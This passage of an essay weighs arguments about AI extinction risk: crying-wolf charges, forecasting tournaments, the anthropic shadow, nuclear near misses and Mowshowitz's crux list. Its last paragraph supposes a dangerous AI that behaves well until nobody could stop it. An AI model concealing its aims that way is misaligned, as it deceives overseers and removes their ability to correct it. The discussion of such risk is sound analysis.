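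Alexander shows that deBoer's 0.033 per cent is the wrong starting point for a man-made danger, because it would imply that nuclear weapons were as likely to appear in any century of the Stone Age as in the twentieth. He doesn't establish a better number, and says that evidence should quickly override any starting figure. For example, the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure.

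### Crying wolf about AI itself

Some sceptics think AI has already built up a record of false alarms. At a *New York Times* DealBook Summit, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once expected trains and electric power to end the world. Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. New Yorkers were afraid of electricity in the 1880s because badly installed overhead wires were killing people. The panel's moderator, the *Times* columnist Kevin Roose, said more narrowly that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

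The best-known warnings of 2023 don't fit Roose's description very well. None of the three most prominent, the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, gave a date or said that the models of the day were about to cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that year that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Roose's description fits some other advocates better. The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules in 2023 for models smaller than one Meta had already released to the public. This was a proposal for regulation, but a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction.

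In the 1990s and 2000s, Eric Drexler and others feared that self-copying nanomachines would consume the planet. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology of that kind by 2010, but it never arrived. This is much better evidence for the track-record argument than the coffee example, because Yudkowsky now warns about AI using much the same style of reasoning. However, the error mostly counts against his sense of timing, because nobody has built the machines and found them harmless.

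Alexander answers the crying-wolf charge in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay from late 2024. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because he said only that each dose might not be safe.

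How much credibility a warning loses when nothing happens depends on how confident it was. Alexander considers two theories about Vladimir Putin. In the first, each new weapon the West gives Ukraine carries a 2 per cent chance that he uses a nuclear weapon. In the second, the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike should still give the first theory 48.5 per cent. Alexander contrasts this with "Penny Panic", who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. If she puts the chance at 90 per cent, three normal Republican terms are enough to destroy her credibility. Her listeners should then return to whatever they believed before they met her, as in the sum about alarms.

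He thinks AI resembles the drug because its power increases with every generation, and it would be surprising if it never became dangerous, by which he means able to hack important systems or help terrorists. Most people would grant him that, but it doesn't follow from AI's growing power that some later generation could kill everyone. Confidence in a prediction should also fall eventually if the event keeps not happening. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a thing will happen within 1,000 days, and has no idea which day, should be down to about even odds after 990 days without it.

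Years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against most of the current warnings. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If a listener thought an estimate of 10 per cent and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent equally likely to be right, ten safe years would lower their confidence in the higher estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. That warning is even harder to score because it gives neither a number nor a date. People who make such warnings therefore deserve little credit for never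 having been proved wrong.

### What good forecasters make of the record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people forecast world events much better than others, and the best of them are known as superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group he works with, held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months making forecasts about threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

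In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied why 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, disagreed with 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so neither median measures general opinion. But each side could state the other's case accurately, so the disagreement is unlikely to have been simply a misunderstanding.

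Base rates were part of the dispute. A sceptic with the alias Blake cited Y2K as a reason to distrust scenarios built on theory. When the organisers asked for the other side's best arguments, Blake wrote that sceptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". But the sceptics mostly relied on an assumption that the world usually changes slowly and a distrust of theoretical arguments with many steps, rather than on old panics. Such arguments are a better reference class than panics about coffee and bicycles, because the case for AI risk is plainly one of them.

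The worried group also had a base rate. Less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. This comparison is also imperfect, because people design AI systems and can test them first, while the mammals had no such control over humans. One member lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

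Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, not far below the worried group's 40. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who cite superforecasters as proof that there is nothing to worry about have therefore misread their forecasts.

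A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued in the sceptics' favour that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if the case for AI risk can't persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, it is probably not good enough to be an exception. That reasoning depends on whether their record is good on AI. By September 2025, 38 of the questions in the institute's existential risk forecasting tournament had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the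 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

The rest of the results give the sceptics some support. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and simply predicting no change beat the typical individual. People who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about the long run than people who forecast badly. So the superforecasters' mistakes about AI don't show that the worried experts are right about extinction, but they do weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters.

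Later forecasts were also mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of them and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. It appears to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasters did overestimate progress on at least one test in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most also rightly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. But the assumption that the world usually changes slowly has been a poor guide to what AI can do.

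Superforecasters' views have since moved closer to those of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a bigger effect on society than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters' expectations had risen more. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would outperform strong professionals at almost all non-physical work before 2100. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

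The same panel of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. The figure for 2100 depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

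AI models give more pessimistic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models as 12.3 per cent by 2100. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers do not yet know how well they do on other kinds. Hinton, who calls a 10 per cent chance of doom "not unreasonable", says that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

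## What humanity's survival so far can prove

The survival argument starts from the fact that nothing has destroyed humanity yet. One reply is that people would see the same record of survival however dangerous the world was, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a LessWrong post, says that people look at the past through "alive-tinted glasses", which can make terrible odds of survival look like certainty. Another reply is that humanity has come close to disaster several times, so luck may explain much of its survival.

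### The anthropic shadow

A *selection effect* is a distortion in evidence caused by how people came to observe it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that one such effect, which they call the anthropic shadow, makes observers underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left no observers.

Their model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. The chance that survivors will find the disaster in their past is then

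PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the disaster happened and people survived it. The denominator is the chance that anyone is left at all. Suppose the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 have survivors. So 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of those, about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their history. The true chance of an eruption was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high.

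This gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier. If nobody could survive a disaster, nobody would find it in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that if such a collision had ever destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it.

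They write mainly about natural dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and admit that ancient history is generally a poor source of information about man-made ones. So even if they are right, the formula at most removes a reason to think AI is safe, without giving any reason to think it is dangerous.

### Whether survival is evidence

The formula is correct, but it uses a known P to predict what survivors will find. People who study the past want to do the reverse and estimate P from what they have found.

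Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains the difference with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Whenever his dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but today she stays quiet throughout. People with quiet dogs will, on average, have tossed fewer heads than their coins would normally produce. Jacob has counted his heads, though, so he can ignore the dog. If he got k heads in n tosses, the probability of that result and a quiet dog is proportional to

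P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

where P is the coin's chance of heads and Q is the chance that the dog stays quiet after one. The last term is the same whatever P is, so it makes no difference when Jacob compares one value of P with another. If heads are eruptions and a bark is extinction, this is the supervolcano model. Once people know how many eruptions there have been, the fact that they are alive adds nothing to their estimate of how often eruptions happen.

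According to Thomas, two effects cancel out. The record that survivors see understates the danger, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But they leave out that long survival is itself evidence that the danger is small.

Defenders of the shadow can answer that Jacob might have heard a bark, whereas no human could have observed human extinction. So Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so when it survives, she reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for him to conclude anything else.

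Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent a century. Humanity would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting three centuries at the lower risk and a 12.5 per cent chance at the higher one. After three safe centuries, the probability that the higher risk is correct should fall from 50 to about 11 per cent. On the opposing view it stays at 50 per cent, because anyone able to ask about the risk was certain to have survived.

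Toby Crisford and Jessica Taylor raised similar objections to the anthropic shadow before Thomas did. The economist Philip Trammell mentions their posts in a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), where he calls the paper "remarkably clear and definitive". Trammell also worked through a smaller example, in which the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent. Surviving one year lowers the probability of the higher risk to 36 per cent, and he gets that answer from both of the main theories about how to reason from one's own existence.

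The shadow may still apply in one special case, where a vast number of inhabited planets all face the same risk. Some would have survivors even if the risk were high, so the existence of survivors somewhere is no evidence that the risk is low. But to keep the estimate at 50 per cent, people must also compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history, and it is hard to say what the same point would be or why only those observers should count. Turchin defends a weaker version of the shadow, saying that the objections limit its power but don't completely disprove it. Thomas admits that one of his assumptions, about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, is open to dispute.

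Thomas has the better argument. If survival could never count as evidence, a preacher could predict the end of the world every Sunday for fifty years without losing credibility.

### Natural risks and new ones

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they are almost certain the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

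They also check whether selection could have misled them. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so that any scientists would find a long past behind them. In their simplest model, allowing for this loosens the strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2, because if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. The distortion becomes severe only if science almost never arrives early. They find that implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before most other people. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary, so this dispute makes little difference to the result.

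The survival argument therefore works well for asteroids and volcanoes but not for AI, because the limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say there is no similar guarantee for newer dangers, and mention artificial general intelligence as one that future technology might bring.

The same calculation shows how little a short record can prove. By the one-in-ten standard, 81 years with nuclear weapons rule out only an extinction risk above about 2.8 per cent a year, and the four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only one above about 44 per cent a year. These figures hold only if the risk is constant, which is a poor assumption for AI because it is still improving quickly.

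### Failures that would have left witnesses

Selection doesn't explain why most of the predictions failed either. If people are certain to survive a disaster, Q is 1 and the formula gives P, so survivors find the disaster in their past exactly as often as it happens. The Y2K bug was never going to kill everyone, and billions of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines if they had come.

Few disasters could leave no one alive to look back on them. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The LessWrong post about alive-tinted glasses claims that the bias also affects lesser crises and grows with their severity. That may be true, but the effect would usually be small. Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance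 of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity. If Q is set at 0.9 to account for the people killed, survivors would find the disaster in their past 47 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

### Cuba and Petrov

A *near miss* is an event that almost caused a disaster. Near misses leave witnesses, so they can be evidence about disasters that have never happened.

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, while his military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion. They didn't know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The same day, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried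 a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, until a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. He reported a false alarm before he could be sure it was one. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

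Estimates of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 vary widely. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", as quoted by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 in 100. The peaceful outcome does little to show which of them was right. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 3 and a risk of 1 in 100 equally plausible should still give the higher figure a 40 per cent chance of being right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that if even 0.1 per cent of nuclear wars led to extinction, Kennedy's odds would put that year's extinction risk at more than four times their most cautious limit on the risk from natural causes.

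Sceptics can answer that the safeguards held. Petrov's job was to report launches, and he had no authority to start a war. If he had passed on the alarm, his superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing, and they might also have doubted that the Americans would attack with only five missiles. On this view, officers who doubt alarms are one of the safeguards. That is reasonable, but in both cases the safeguards included one man's judgement, and nobody can know what another officer would have done or how his superiors would have reacted.

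A sceptic can also say that "near" is a matter of judgement. Ćirković and colleagues say that the Toba eruption may have cut the human population to about 1,000, and call it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. People who list nuclear near misses also choose their cases with hindsight, much as Pessimists Archive does with panics. If ten crises had each carried a 1 in 3 chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been under 2 per cent, so most events on a long list of near misses cannot have been very near.

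Most of humanity would probably survive the first weeks of a nuclear war, so selection can't explain why nobody has seen one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence that the yearly risk is not very high. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test would have been about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 46 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent is thus consistent with the record, but it would still make nuclear war more likely than not within the next century.

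### Whether nuclear war would have ended civilisation

Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, rejects the assumption that a nuclear war would be the end. He thinks humanity could recover from one that killed a hundred million people, as it has from other devastating wars. By his account, people first feared the explosions, and then a permanently radioactive planet. In the 1980s they began to fear *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities rises above the rain clouds, blocks sunlight for years and causes famines that kill billions.

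He argues that the models predicting nuclear winter came largely from activist scientists who wanted to frighten world leaders, and names Ehrlich as one of the campaign's chief organisers. He says the models have failed two tests. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared much faster than the models implied.

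The tests are worth taking seriously, but the scientists' motives are not evidence about soot. The oil fires refuted some alarming forecasts made at the time, although a burning oil well is a poor substitute for a burning city. The Canadian fires support both sides. Sunlight warmed the soot, which lifted the smoke from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Nuclear winter is supposed to begin this way, but the smoke then disappeared sooner than expected.

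Other scientists still take the danger seriously. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures depend heavily on how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had earlier calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot that high. Landau-Taylor can therefore reasonably doubt nuclear winter, but can't reasonably treat it as refuted.

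Even 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion people alive, so he is probably right that a nuclear war would not cause extinction. His confidence about civilisation is harder to justify. The Second World War, his main comparison, killed a far smaller share of the world's population, and nobody has seen what happens to an industrial society after more than half the world has starved.

### Mowshowitz on the burden of proof

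Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, lists questions on which people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe might depend in *The Crux List* (2023). One is whether, when the future is very uncertain, people should assume that it will all work out, since "we're still here" and nobody has established a particular dangerous scenario. Another is whether they should instead assume that disaster is likely, because most possible arrangements of atoms don't include us. A third is whether everyone who warns of doom is "always automatically to be assumed to be wrong".

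He leaves all three as questions, though the wording of the last makes his own answer fairly obvious. The last is also the least useful, since few sceptics would say "always", and the track-record argument requires only that such warnings deserve little weight. The other two, about uncertainty, are better. Anyone who assumes safety by default has to defend that assumption, as does anyone who assumes doom. A long record of survival is a good reason to assume safety from asteroids, but hardly any reason to assume safety from a new danger. The point about atoms is no better as a defence of doom, because the future will develop from a present full of people trying to stay alive, so it will not be a random arrangement of atoms.

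*The Crux List* also asks whether people who demand a specific scenario would be justified in concluding, if that scenario doesn't occur, that things will go well. They would be justified only if things could go badly in no other way. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and one detailed scenario accounts for a tenth of that. Ruling out that scenario should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

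He also asks whether a lack of "warning shots", smaller failures that show the danger early, would be strong evidence that there is little to warn about. That depends on how a dangerous AI would behave. Years without accidents would be reassuring if it would usually cause small accidents before large ones, but very weak evidence of safety if it would behave well until nobody could stop it.
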